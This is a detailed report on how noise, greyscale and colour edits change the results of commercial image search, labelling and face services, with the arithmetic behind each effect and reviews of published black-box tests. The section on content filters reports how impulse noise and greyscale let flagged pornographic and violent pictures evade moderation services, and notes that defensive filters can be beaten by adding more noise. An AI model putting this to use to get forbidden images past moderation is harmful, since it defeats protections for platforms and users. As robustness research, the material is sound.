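# How small changes to a picture alter the results of image search and image labelling services

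## How image search and labelling services handle a picture

In a reverse image search, the user uploads a picture to a search engine, which returns copies of it, similar pictures, or pages that contain them. An image labelling service instead returns words for what the picture shows, usually with a confidence score for each. Google has accepted pictures as queries since 2011 (Kellett, 2026, *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*). Microsoft's Bing, the Russian company Yandex and the specialist engine TinEye also offer reverse image search. Ordinary edits such as adding noise, shifting colours or converting to grey can change what these services return, even when a person still recognises the picture at once.

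Whether a changed answer is a mistake depends on the task, and a single upload button often serves three tasks.

### Copies, similar pictures and names

Some people use these services to find copies of a picture, meaning files that descend from the same original. Others want similar pictures, meaning other photographs of the same thing or the same sort of thing. Others want words that describe what the picture shows.

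*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) arranges degrees of likeness as nested levels. Exact duplicates, identical bit for bit, are at the centre. The next level is near-exact duplicates, which differ in ways people hardly see, such as compression. Edited copies come next, followed by different photographs of the same object, and then photographs of different objects in the same category. Copy search covers the levels up to edited copies, while similar-picture search also covers the outer levels.

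A copy search should still find a photograph after it has been converted to greyscale. *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection* (2019) lists black-and-white conversion, along with cropping and rescaling, among the changes that leave two files near-duplicates of one digital source. A similar-picture search that returns other grey photographs for a grey query is not clearly wrong, since grey photographs do look alike. A labelling service should keep a label such as "banana" after the conversion but drop "yellow".

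FotoForensics' *Tutorial*, a guide for people who investigate photographs, notes that a copy search is unlikely to match two pictures of one chair taken from different angles, although anybody can see that it is the same chair. TinEye's engine likewise finds cropped, resized and colour-adjusted copies, but the company states that the engine cannot recognise the contents of any image.

Other services combine search and labelling in one reply. Google Cloud's developer manual *Detect Web entities and pages* gives a sample reply for a carnival photograph, which lists web pages with matching images, a separate group of visually similar images, and a best-guess label, "rio carnival 2019 dancers". Google Cloud also shows scored concepts in such a reply, including "Carnival" at 0.7166. A report that Google failed on an edited picture is therefore unclear unless it states which of these fields changed.

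### From upload to results

The systems whose designs are public follow much the same steps, starting with shrinking the picture to a standard size. In an old, undated account of how it sorted duplicates, Yandex describes reducing a fragment of the picture to 16×16 pixels. Douze and colleagues tried one method that works on 32×32 pixels and another, the neural network Multigrain, that takes pictures measuring 512 pixels along the longer side.

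Next, the system turns the pixels into a code that it can compare quickly. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 can find only exact duplicates, because changing a single byte gives a completely different value. A perceptual hash is a short code designed to stay nearly the same after small edits. Yandex's old signature consisted of 256 numbers, one brightness value for each pixel of the shrunken fragment. The program grouped pictures with identical fragments, picked out those that shared at least two fragments, then shrank the whole matching area to about 60×60 pixels and compared again. Because the signature held only brightness, a greyscale copy could keep almost the same signature if the conversion weighted the colours as Yandex's brightness formula did.

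The other common code is the embedding, the list of numbers by which a trained network represents a picture, so that similar pictures lie close together. Nobody decides what each number stands for; training settles it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Web-Scale Responsive Visual Search at Bing*, describe one network that learned from triplets, each a query picture with two candidates and a human verdict on which candidate was more like the query. With f for the embedding, training pushes down the quantity

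|f(query) − f(closer)|² − |f(query) − f(other)|² + margin

until it reaches zero, at which point the closer candidate leads by at least the margin. The network thus learns to put together what the judges put together. If the triplets included few noisy or grey pictures, nothing in the formula determines where such pictures will land. Some training does cover edits explicitly: Multigrain's pulls several altered versions of a picture towards one embedding. Large operators may also use both codes. Facebook's system, as Douze and colleagues described it in 2021, extracted conventional hashes and embeddings from each upload and searched for billions of images a day in a database of hundreds of millions.

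The engine then compares the picture with its index, a store of codes for pictures it has already collected. Bing's index in 2018 held tens of billions of images, far too many to compare in full, so the engine narrowed them down in rounds. It first described every picture by a handful of "visual words", each the nearest entry in a fixed dictionary of patterns, and kept only the index pictures that shared visual words with the query. This left several million candidates within milliseconds. Comparing a single compressed embedding for each picture reduced these to thousands. The full ranking model then ordered the remaining pictures using several embeddings, category and face features, dominant colour, the text of the hosting page and data from users' clicks.

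Bing's engineers reduced an embedding of 2,048 numbers to 100, split those into 25 groups of four, and for each group stored only which of 256 reference points was nearest. This cut the embedding from eight kilobytes to 25 bytes, while the engine's relevance score fell only from 71.84 to 70.81. Rounding of this sort can hide a small change or magnify it. If an edit moves the query slightly but leaves it nearest to the same reference points, the comparison gives exactly the same result, but if an equally small movement brings it nearest to a different one, the code changes. An edit can have a larger effect in the visual-word round, where the engine drops any index picture that no longer shares a visual word with the query before measuring its similarity.

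A service can find words for a picture in two ways. It can use a network to compute them from the pixels, with a score for each label the network has learned, or it can take them from web pages that host copies of the picture. Yandex illustrated the second method with a photograph of a long blue car that has forty duplicates on the web: fifteen are tagged "car", ten "blue car", five "green car" and ten "long". "Car" appears on 30 of the 40 and gets a weight of 0.75, "blue" and "long" get 0.25 each, and "green" gets 0.125. If an edited upload no longer matches its copies, a service that uses this method can lose the right word even though it is no worse at recognising cars. Google acknowledges that Lens, its visual search tool, may use words and other metadata from the host site for ranking. TinEye uses neither image names nor metadata, so its results are easier to interpret when testing the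 effect of edits.

### How one result overtakes another

Suppose that an engine scores candidates by the inner product, as Multigrain does: it multiplies the query's embedding q and the candidate's embedding number by number and adds up the products. Result a then stands above result b as long as q·a is greater than q·b, which is the same as q·(a − b) > 0. An edit to the picture moves the query's embedding to q′. Result a gives way to result b as soon as

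q′·(a − b) < 0.

If d is the movement q′ − q, the condition becomes d·(b − a) > q·(a − b). The right side is a's original lead, and the left side is how much the movement favours b. For example, if the embeddings have length 1, a scores 0.83, b scores 0.82, and a and b are 0.5 apart, then moving the query just over 0.02, about 2% of its length, in the direction from a to b is enough to put b ahead of a.

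The effect of a movement depends heavily on its direction, though. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has only about 1/45 of its length along any one line, so it would have to be some 45 times as long to have the same effect. An optimised perturbation exploits this difference. It is a change computed to push the result the wrong way while staying hard to see. Ordinary edits can still do harm, because noise that is random in the pixels may not be random in the embedding, and greyscale conversion is not random in either. If the network has learned to separate grey photographs from coloured ones, the conversion moves every query towards the grey ones, which favours a grey candidate b each time.

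The inequality is exact for inner-product scores, and also for distances when all embeddings have the same length. In 2018, Bing's final ranking round used a model built from decision trees, where the ranking can jump at a threshold, so no such simple formula applies. A small change to the picture can still reorder results whose scores are close.

When two near-equal search results swap places, the user is barely affected. A small change in score can matter more in copy detection, which reports a match only when the score passes a cut-off, and larger collections need a higher cut-off. Douze and colleagues give an example with one million reference pictures, in which a detector finds 6,000 of 10,000 copies and raises 1,500 false alarms, a precision of 80%. With ten million reference pictures and the same cut-off, the false alarms grow to 15,000 and precision falls to about 29%. Operators therefore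 act only on high scores, so an edit that lowers the score of a true copy can leave it unreported, even if it would still have come first in a ranking.

Labels behave similarly. A typical classifier has a list of weights for each label and, ignoring constants, its top label is the one whose weights have the largest inner product with the picture. In Google's example for Lens, the software rates a dog as 95% German shepherd and 5% corgi, and the user might see only the German shepherd. An edit could greatly lower that 95% without changing the displayed breed, which would switch suddenly once another breed scored higher.

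### The ordinary edits in formulas

A digital colour picture stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017), an early test of a labelling service, used two kinds of noise that also occur when cameras record pictures and networks transmit them. Impulse noise of density p replaces a value x by

- 0 with probability p/2,
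- 255 with probability p/2,
- and leaves it alone with probability 1 − p.

Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Software then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255.

The colour edits contain no chance. A hue shift describes each pixel by hue, saturation and brightness, with hue H as an angle on the colour wheel, and turns the wheel: H′ = (H + θ) mod 360. Keeping one colour channel sets the other two to zero, so that (R, G, B) becomes, for instance, (R, 0, 0). Greyscale conversion replaces all three values by the weighted sum

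Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

with the largest weight on green because the eye is most sensitive to it.

Converting a picture to grey can make two different colours identical. For the red (200, 50, 50), the sum is 59.8 + 29.35 + 5.7 = 94.85, and for the green (50, 126, 50) it is 14.95 + 73.96 + 5.7 = 94.61. Both round to grey 95, so a flat red shape on a flat green background of these colours disappears. In a real photograph, only shading and texture would distinguish the two. Keeping only the blue channel also makes the two colours identical, at (0, 0, 50). Turning the hue by 120 degrees changes the red to (50, 200, 50), whose grey value is 138, so a hue shift can alter even a fingerprint based only on brightness.

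Shrinking the picture, the first step in the pipeline, removes some of the noise. If a system reduces a picture of 1,024×1,024 pixels to 32×32 by averaging, each new pixel is the mean of 1,024 old ones, and independent Gaussian noise falls by a factor of 32, the square root of 1,024. Noise with a σ of 25.5, which is quite visible as grain, falls to 0.8. Impulse noise has a larger lasting effect. If it replaces a share p of the pixel values, the replacements average 127.5, so the shrunken picture shifts towards mid-grey and loses a share p of its contrast. Averaging leaves colour edits unchanged. Hashes computed on small grids should therefore withstand noise better than networks that take in pictures 512 pixels across, but this is a prediction from arithmetic and would need testing on each service.

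### What counts as a small change

Researchers often measure the size of an edit by PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the values of the original and of the changed picture:

PSNR = 10·log10(255²/MSE).

The measure is given in decibels, and a higher value means the altered picture is closer to the original. The 2017 noise paper and *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019), a later test that added rotation and greyscale conversion, both give 20 to 40 decibels as the usual range. The 2017 paper used the measure on pictures that a filter had cleaned, which is more favourable than using it on the noisy ones.

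For impulse noise there is a ceiling that no choice of photograph can lift. When noise strikes a value x, the expected squared error is ½x² + ½(255 − x)². This is smallest at x = 127.5, where it equals 255²/4. Noise strikes a share p of the values, so the expected MSE is at least p·255²/4, and the PSNR that goes with it is at most

10·log10(4/p).

An individual picture can exceed this by chance, but with millions of values the difference is very small. The expected error is highest in black and white areas, at 255²/2, which lowers the result by another 3 decibels.

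| Noise density p | PSNR ceiling | Pixels with at least one struck value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.0 dB | 3.0% |
| 4% | 20.0 dB | 11.5% |
| 14.25% | 14.5 dB | 36.9% |
| 35% | 10.6 dB | 72.5% |

The last column assumes that the noise strikes the three colour values of a pixel independently. At any density above 4%, the PSNR falls below the usual range for any photograph. At 35%, noise has struck at least one colour value in nearly three pixels out of four, which is not a small change numerically. Gaussian noise has more room to stay within the usual range. Without clipping, its MSE is σ², so a σ of 25.5 gives a PSNR of 20 decibels and a σ of 2.55 gives 40.

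Decibels are a poor guide to how much a change bothers people. Converting a picture that is half the red and half the green from the example above to black and white gives a score of 12.9 decibels against the original. That is about the best score possible for a picture with impulse noise in 20% of its values, yet few people would consider a clean black-and-white photograph as badly damaged as the noisy one. PSNR measures only how far the values moved, so it can't distinguish a deliberate filter from an error.

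A "small" edit can be one that a person would not notice, or one that leaves the subject recognisable. Most ordinary edits are small only in the second, weaker sense. They can fairly be called "benign-looking" if the picture might pass for an old print, a bad transmission or a photo someone chose to filter, but they are not invisible. A demonstration with 35% noise should therefore not cause the same alarm as one with changes nobody can see.

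### What the services offer today, and what they keep to themselves

Dounia Berrada, an engineering director at Google, explained in *Ask a Techspert* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) that in the search engine's AI Mode, the Gemini model analyses the picture together with the user's question and decides which tools, such as Lens, to use. The system can now search for several objects in the picture at once and write up the findings as one response; Kellett puts the number of sub-queries in the dozens. Google lists the possible results of an ordinary picture query as AI overviews, results for objects in the picture, similar images, and websites with the same or a similar image. An edit to the picture might change which objects the model picks out, which tool it calls, how Lens ranks the candidates or how the summary is worded, and a tester may not be able to tell from the answer which of these happened.

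Microsoft says Bing Visual Search returns pages that use the image, related images and products, and uses AI to help understand the content. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, last updated in March 2025, lists the factors that generally determine how image results rank: relevance, quality, freshness, authority and popularity, none of which is a visual feature. Elsewhere, Microsoft says higher-quality images can improve the responses, but does not say how much quality a query image can lose before the results get worse.

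Yandex's undated help page *Image search* says the service uses "computer vision algorithms" to find exact copies and similar images, such as kittens of the same breed. Yandex gave more detail earlier, when it introduced its reverse image search to international users. It explained that the engine turned a picture into "visual phrases", discarded pictures in its index that lacked the same phrases, and ranked the rest by the position of their key features. It also acknowledged that it could not yet tell users what they had photographed.

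TinEye still searches for copies of a picture, according to its undated help pages. Its index covers billions of images but typically leaves out those from social media, and TinEye explains that an empty result means only that the index holds no match. If an edited photograph returns nothing, a tester can't attribute that to the edit unless the unedited photograph returns a match.

The four companies' descriptions omit the size to which they shrink a query image, the exact fingerprint or network that encodes it, the cut-off for a match, and the dates on which they replace a model. Hu and colleagues' account of Bing provides much of this information for 2018. Microsoft's current help pages do not indicate how much of that design is still in use.

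## Noise and greyscale tests on image labelling services

Companies keep their models private, so outsiders can test a labelling service only by uploading pictures and comparing the labels it returns. Researchers call this a black-box test. Two papers, from 2017 and 2019, used this method with ordinary edits. Both report that at least one service failed on nearly every picture, but they define failure too differently for their figures to be compared directly.

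### Google's demonstration page, April 2017

Hossein Hosseini, Baicen Xiao and Radha Poovendran of the University of Washington ran the tests for *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* on 7 April 2017. Google had recently launched Cloud Vision, which takes a picture from a customer's software and returns labels for it, along with any faces and text it finds. The team used Google's public demonstration page for the service.

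The researchers uploaded each picture unedited and recorded the service's output. They then added impulse noise at a density of 5% and uploaded the picture again, raising the density by 5 percentage points each time until all the labels were unrelated to the original ones. For portraits, they stopped when the service no longer found the face, and for pictures of text, they stopped when it no longer read any of the text.

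Noise misled Google's service at an average density of 14.25% on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection of labelled pictures, and a density of 35% was enough for all 100. Faces needed more noise, with an average of 23.8% on 40 portraits, half of women and half of men. In the team's published examples, a teapot was labelled "biology" at 10%, a house first labelled "property" was labelled "ecosystem" at 15%, and an airplane was labelled "bird" at 20%.

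The most detailed example is an antelope photograph with 10% noise. The right-hand column gives the labels for the noisy picture after filtering.

| Original | With 10% impulse noise | Noisy picture after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal 92% | Ecosystem 84% | Mammal 92% |
| Gazelle 91% | Leaf 65% | Gazelle 91% |
| Vertebrate 90% | Forest 64% | Vertebrate 90% |
| Wildlife 87% | Flower 57% | Wildlife 88% |
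| Springbok 87% | | Springbok 86% |
| Impala 86% | | Impala 86% |
| Fauna 85% | | Fauna 85% |
| Antelope 83% | | Antelope 84% |

Gazelle, springbok and impala are different animals, but each label scored above 85%, so the scores were not shares of a fixed total. To produce the middle column, the noise must have pushed eight scores of 83% or more below the level at which the page displayed a label, and lifted four others above it. Two labels with nearly equal scores swapping places could not explain that change. "Ecosystem" is loosely true of a wildlife photograph, but a customer searching a collection for antelopes would have missed this one.

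The tests used a lot of noise, although the university's news item, UW ECE's *UW Security Researchers Show that Google's AI Tool for Image Analysis Cannot Cope with Noise* (2017), called it "a small amount of noise". The formula in the paper draws the noise separately for each colour value, so the average density of 14.25% spoils about 37% of the pixels, and the 23.8% needed for the portraits spoils 56%. Both densities are far above the 4% at which the PSNR drops out of its usual range. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020), a paper on how companies document such services, reported that the service failed with "as little as 10% noise". That density was enough for the teapot and the antelope, but it is well below the average.

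The average is approximate. Because the noise rose in steps of 5%, a photograph that first failed at 15% might already have failed at 11%. If more noise always makes the labels worse, the true average lies between 9.25% and 14.25%. Luck could also have lowered the figure, because each upload was another chance to find a noise pattern that worked, and the team stopped at the first success. They report no repeated tests at the same density.

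Hosseini and colleagues also relied on their own judgement that a person would still recognise the objects. Few people would dispute that at 10% noise, but at 35% it would have been worth checking with a few viewers. For Gaussian noise, they report only "similar results", without giving its strength, and claim that they could always change the output with enough of it. Enough noise will make any picture unrecognisable to people too, so the claim adds little without figures.

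### A hundred cats and four services, 2019

Dou Goodman and Tao Wei of Baidu X-Lab, part of the Chinese search company Baidu, extended the testing to Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai, a company that specialises in image recognition. For *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* they took 100 cat photographs from ImageNet, cut them to 224×224 pixels, and applied four edits at four strengths each:

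- impulse noise at densities of 1, 2, 3 and 4%
- Gaussian noise with a setting called "var" at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20
- rotation by 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees, with black filling the corners
- "monochromatization", which meant keeping only the blue, green or red channel, or converting to grey

An edit succeeded if the top label was anything other than "cat". The escape rate is the share of pictures for which that happened.

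| Service | Unedited cats with "cat" as top label | Escape rate of an edit that changes nothing | Highest escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The last column appears to hold the worst result for each service over all sixteen settings, so we cannot tell which edit produced Google's 0.98. Goodman and Wei report that both kinds of noise reached roughly 100% on every service except Amazon's. They suspect that Amazon cleans up pictures before labelling them, but they could not check. They plot the rates for greyscale and single-channel pictures but do not discuss separate numbers for them. This is unfortunate because greyscale is the only one of the four edits that people routinely apply on purpose.

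Microsoft's service has a poor baseline, putting "cat" first for only 58 of the 100 unedited cats. An escape rate of 1.0 is still meaningful, since it means that the edits displaced the right label on all 58. But the poor baseline would badly distort a middling rate. A rate of 0.6 would mean that the edits displaced the right label on only 18 cats at Microsoft, which had already missed 42, and on 57 at Google.

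Microsoft's software could probably recognise cats too, since it labelled 98 of 100 other animals correctly. More likely, it often ranked another word above "cat". In the 2017 antelope example, Google's top label for the clean photograph was "mammal", and "antelope" came eighth. If Goodman and Wei had accepted only "antelope" as the right answer, that photograph would have counted as an escape before anyone edited it.

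The same rule is awkward for greyscale. Suppose a service labels a grey photograph of a cat "monochrome" first and "cat" second. Both labels are true and most users would be content, but this counts as a failure under the rule. Goodman and Wei do not list the labels that the grey cats received, so it is unclear how often this happened. Keeping only one colour channel is a harsher edit than greyscale. Blue has so little weight in the greyscale formula that even the brightest spot in a blue-only picture is as dark as a grey of 29 out of 255.

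They also tried a stronger edit of their own, which blends a second picture into the first. It reached an escape rate of at least 0.98 on all four services, including Amazon's. But the rates came close to 100% only when the cat made up 10 to 20% of the blend, and a service that labels such a blend as the other picture is arguably right.

In the paper's one reverse image search example, Google Images gave "cat" for a photograph of a cat, "flesh" for the same photograph with Gaussian noise, and "rat" for a version without its normal colours. Goodman and Wei do not specify the strength of the noise, whether the third picture was grey or a single channel, or which part of Google's reply they read. ImageNet's photographs come from the web, so if the words came from Google's best guess, "cat" may have come from pages with copies of the photograph. The colour change may then only have broken the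 match with those copies, without a network mistaking a cat for a rat. The example used one picture and one query per version, so it shows only that this happened once.

### Greyscale on content filters

*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) reports greyscale results for a related type of live service, the filters that websites use to block forbidden pictures. It tested filters from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. The researchers collected 100 pictures of each kind of content, shrank them to 224×224 pixels, and discarded every picture that a filter had failed to flag before editing. They counted an edit as successful only if the filter's verdict changed completely, so a drop from "very likely" to "likely" did not qualify. Discarding those pictures and requiring a complete change make this a better design than that of the cat test.

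| Filter | Pictures flagged before editing | Share that escaped after greyscale conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, pornography | 84 | 11% |
| Microsoft, pornography | 54 | 22% |
| Google, pornography | 90 | 4% |
| Baidu, pornography | 95 | 0% |
| Alibaba, pornography | 67 | 0% |
| Google, violence | 30 | 31% |
| Baidu, violence | 32 | 84% |
| Alibaba, violence | 67 | 19% |
| Amazon, politicians | 57 | 7% |
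| Baidu, politicians | 45 | 20% |
| Alibaba, politicians | 49 | 33% |

Converting pictures to greyscale had little effect on most of these filters. The exception was Baidu's violence filter, though that result rests on only 32 pictures. Li and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Colour may matter more for detecting violence, where blood is a cue, but Google's and Alibaba's violence filters failed far less often.

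Impulse noise was far more effective than Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues raised the density of the impulse noise until the services changed their labels. At 10%, all the flagged pornographic pictures got past Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while Baidu and Alibaba required a higher density. With Gaussian noise, at a strength the paper does not state, about half of the pictures got past Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and 2 to 3% of the pornographic ones got past Baidu and Alibaba.

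These rates do not carry over to labels, because a filter has only a few possible outputs while a labelling service has thousands of possible words. They are still evidence against interpreting the cat test to mean that greyscale and noise defeat a commercial service equally well.

### Why 1 to 4% noise was enough in 2019

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues found that it took 14.25% impulse noise on average to defeat Google's labels. Two years later, Goodman and Wei reported that 4% or less was enough for nearly every cat image. Different definitions of success may account for much of the gap, since Google's service is unlikely to have become so much more fragile in that time. If a noisy image of a cat were labelled "whiskers", "mammal" and "cat", in that order, Goodman and Wei would have counted it as a success, while Hosseini and colleagues would have kept adding noise until all three labels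 were gone.

The size of the pictures may also have contributed. ImageNet photographs are often several hundred pixels on a side. If the 2017 team uploaded them at full size and Google shrank them, the shrinking would have removed some of the noise. A picture that is already 224 pixels wide may not lose noise this way. Li and colleagues also used 224-pixel pictures, and they also found that 10% noise was enough for every picture at three companies, while the 2017 team had needed up to 35%. Their task was different from the 2017 team's, however.

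Google may also have replaced the model in between without announcing it. There is some doubt about the settings too. Elsewhere in the same paper, Goodman and Wei measured how well filters remove impulse noise, using densities from 10 to 40%. These are exactly ten times the densities they list for the live services, and they do not explain the difference.

Their Gaussian noise is harder still to pin down. They call "var" the variance, but their formula squares it, which would make it the standard deviation. On a scale where full brightness is 1, a variance of 0.05 gives

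PSNR = 10·log10(1/0.05) = 13 dB,

and a standard deviation of 0.05 gives

PSNR = 10·log10(1/0.05²) = 26 dB,

leaving aside the clipping of values that fall outside the scale. In ordinary pixel values, the first reading means a typical change of 57 out of 255, which is very heavy grain, and the second a change of 13, which is moderate. At the highest setting, 0.20, the two readings give 7 and 14 decibels. Goodman and Wei made their edits with two software libraries, and in one of them, scikit-image, the noise function has a setting named "var" that is indeed the variance. The heavier noise is therefore the likelier reading. Anyone repeating the test would have to try both.

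### Filters and grey training pictures

The 2017 team also tested whether removing the noise would restore the service's output. They could not change Google's model, so they filtered the noisy pictures before uploading them. They used a weighted-average filter for impulse noise, because neighbouring pixels in a natural photograph usually have similar values, and a filter that smooths out fine detail for Gaussian noise. They filtered all their noisy ImageNet photographs and portraits, and report that the service returned mostly the same output for each as for the original. Filtering also let the service read text in a picture where 35% noise had hidden it.

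With 10% noise, the antelope image should have a PSNR of at most about 16 decibels, and filtering raised it to 33. The filter used only the noisy file, so that file still contained the information needed to recognise the animal, but the service failed to use it. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that Google could make its service more robust by adding a filter, without retraining anything.

That was too optimistic, judging by Li and colleagues' tests of a median filter on the content detectors. The filter sorts the values around each pixel and replaces the pixel's value with the middle one. A stray black or white value falls at one end of the sorted list, so the filter discards it unless noise has affected more than half of the neighbourhood. On pornographic pictures with impulse noise, the filter cut the share that escaped detection from 100% to 8% at Amazon and 7% at Alibaba, but the share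 stayed at 100% at Google and Microsoft. On violent pictures at Google, it fell to 61%.

Li and colleagues let the attacker respond to the filter, which is probably the main difference from the 2017 study. Hosseini and colleagues had filtered pictures with just enough noise to fool the unprotected service. Li and colleagues kept adding noise after the filter was in place. Where a smoothing filter failed against impulse noise, at Microsoft, Baidu and Google, the pictures that fooled the service carried almost twice as much noise as before. A filter therefore makes the attacker add more noise, which is useful because too much noise makes a picture unrecognisable to people as well.

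As a side effect, the smoothing filter raised the share of grey violent pictures that Google missed from 31% to 43%, and the share of grey pornographic pictures that Alibaba missed from zero to 22%. Hosseini and colleagues chose their filter to match noise they had added themselves, but an online service would have to guess the type of noise from the uploaded picture. Li and colleagues doubt that a single filter would work for everything.

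Goodman and Wei tested training as a remedy. Since they could not retrain the commercial models, they built a small stand-in from VGG19, a well-known image network, and trained it on 1,300 photographs of each of four animals (cat, goldfish, white shark and a fish called the tench). During training, they rotated pictures at random and turned them grey with a probability of one half. When labelling pictures, they also applied noise filters and a conversion to grey. They report the following accuracies on edited pictures.

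| Edit | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale or single channel | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Impulse noise | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Random guessing among four equally common animals scores 0.25, so the undefended model was not far above chance on pictures without their normal colours. The drop from 99.5% on clean pictures is large, but the choice of animals may have contributed to it. Goldfish are orange and tench are not, and a network that has to separate only four animals can label many pictures correctly from such a difference. Goodman and Wei attribute the rise to 0.80 to training and preprocessing used together, so it cannot be credited to grey training pictures alone.

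The altered training seems to do little harm to accuracy on clean pictures, which fell from 99.5 to 98.5%, or two more errors in 200 pictures. However, the smoothing filter chosen for Gaussian noise averages over a window 29 pixels wide, about an eighth of the picture's width. A shark is still recognisable after that much blur, but the differences between a springbok and an impala might be lost, and a commercial service has to distinguish thousands of such labels.

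### Later tests of the same companies

No repeat of either labelling test appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how much impulse noise or greyscale conversion changes the labels from today's Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai services. The closest recent work is *Old Tricks, New Models* (July 2026), which found that simple image transformations can still break commercial moderation services. It covers OpenAI, Amazon and Google, whose SafeSearch feature is part of Cloud Vision, the product the Washington team tested in 2017. However, moderation checks whether a picture is acceptable, and that result can change without the labels changing.

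*OODFace* (2024) tested three commercial face-matching services. They rejected none of the clean pictures, between 86 and 100% of those with salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise, and under 8% of those with a colour shift. Noise did more harm than colour changes, as it had with the content filters, though there is no common scale for comparing the amount of noise with the size of a colour shift.

Google's face detection may have become better at coping with noise after 2017. For *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson sent more than five million pictures to Amazon, Microsoft and Google in May 2021, most of them with artificial noise, blur, weather or compression. They counted an error whenever the number of detected faces differed from the number in the clean picture. Google did better on noise than the other two, but it made errors more often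 than Microsoft over all edits combined. They guess that Google might clean noisy pictures first, as the Washington team had recommended, but they had no access to the system. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) also compared the positions of the detected faces. On one collection of portraits, the most damaging edit was impulse noise for Amazon, the grain caused by low light for Microsoft, and artificial snow for Google.

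There is little later evidence on labels. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) changed Google's top label on most of its test pictures, but it used optimised perturbations instead of random noise. The only later comparison of all four companies on noisy pictures is in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021). reCAPTCHA is Google's test for telling people from bots, in which the user picks out the squares of a grid that contain, say, a fire hydrant. Some of the pictures were visibly noisy. The researchers cut out 172 noisy squares that contained the target and sent them to the four services.

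| Service | Named the target | Another fitting label | No label | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 70 | 58 | 0 | 44 |
| Google | 31 | 68 | 32 | 41 |
| Clarifai | 27 | 71 | 0 | 74 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 82 | 9 | 62 |

For one square with a hydrant, Amazon returned "fire hydrant", Google returned "pattern" and "art", and Microsoft returned "grass" and "outdoor". The four columns score the replies better than the method in either earlier paper. Google would fail on at least 141 of the 172 squares under the cat test's rule. It would fail on 73 under the Washington team's rule, or 41 if empty replies are not counted.

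Amazon comes out ahead here, as it did with the cats, but this doesn't confirm that its service handles noise well, because the researchers had no clean versions of these squares for comparison. In a separate trial on 100 live challenges per service, which they had not selected for noise, a solver using Amazon's labels passed 47 and one using Google's passed 19. Amazon's labels may therefore have suited street scenes better, with or without noise. The researchers also suspected that Google had mixed optimised perturbations into some of the pictures, in which case not all the noise was random.

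## Ordinary edits tested on reverse image search engines

The Google Images result that labelled a noisy cat picture "flesh" came from one photograph. *Detecting Internet Visual Plagiarism in Higher Education Photography* (van Heerden, 2014), a master's dissertation from the Central University of Technology in South Africa, tested the same engine on a much larger scale. It examined whether photography lecturers could use Google to catch students who hand in other people's pictures, perhaps after recolouring them. The results are fairly easy to judge because the task is to find copies rather than similar pictures, and each picture in the list either is a copy of the uploaded one or isn't.

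### Three hundred photographs on Google, 2013

Van Heerden typed "objects photography", "people photography" and "places photography" into Google Images and saved 100 pictures from each set of results. Van Heerden then used Photoshop to make three edited copies of each picture: one with all the colour removed, one with the contrast slider raised by 50, and one with the hue shifted by −180 degrees, which moves every colour to the opposite side of the colour wheel. With the originals, that made 1,200 pictures. The dated screenshots of results are from June and July 2013.

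Van Heerden counted only the matches in Google's list of pages with matching images, leaving out the visually similar ones, and opened the web page when a match looked wrong. A search with an unedited photograph of a red ball on a grey floor returned two pictures, one of the ball and one of a red cloth beetroot on a grey table. The precision of that search, the share of returned pictures that were true copies, was 0.5.

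| Version | Searches with any results, of 300 | Searches with a true copy | Pictures returned | Wrong pictures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 289 | 288 | 14,308 | 162 | 0.99 |
| Black and white | 288 | 286 | 14,839 | 1,728 | 0.88 |
| Higher contrast | 289 | 288 | 14,130 | 375 | 0.97 |
| Shifted hue | 253 | 249 | 11,205 | 144 | 0.99 |

The true copies column is a count from the dissertation's picture-by-picture tables. Those tables add up to 252 hue-shift searches that returned results and 339 wrong pictures for contrast, but the dissertation's printed totals are 253 and 375.

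The dissertation's abstract reports that 93.25% of the "adjusted images" retrieved results, but that figure (1,119 of 1,200) includes 300 unedited pictures. For the 900 edited pictures, the rate was 92.2%. It varied by edit, at 96% for black and white, 96% for contrast and 84% for shifted hue.

Google could match 288 of the pictures before any edit. It found a true copy for 823 of the 864 edited versions of those pictures, or 95%. It found none for two of the 288 pictures after their colour was removed and for 39 after their hue was shifted, but raising the contrast caused no failures.

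The numbers of pictures returned are less reliable. A photograph of a hip hop dancer returned 41 pictures unedited and 395 in black and white, of which 394 were true copies. A portrait of a woman returned 31 pictures unedited and 335 with higher contrast. The edits can't have added copies to the web, so the length of Google's list must have varied for other reasons. Van Heerden doesn't report repeating searches with the same file, which would have measured this variation.

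### Why greyscale and shifted hue failed differently

Van Heerden concluded that desaturated pictures "may prove more difficult to detect". The tables do not really support this, because Google found a copy of nearly every black-and-white picture, though it occasionally listed many unrelated pictures as well. Of the 288 black-and-white searches with results, 218 returned only true copies, and six of the others produced 884 of the 1,728 wrong pictures.

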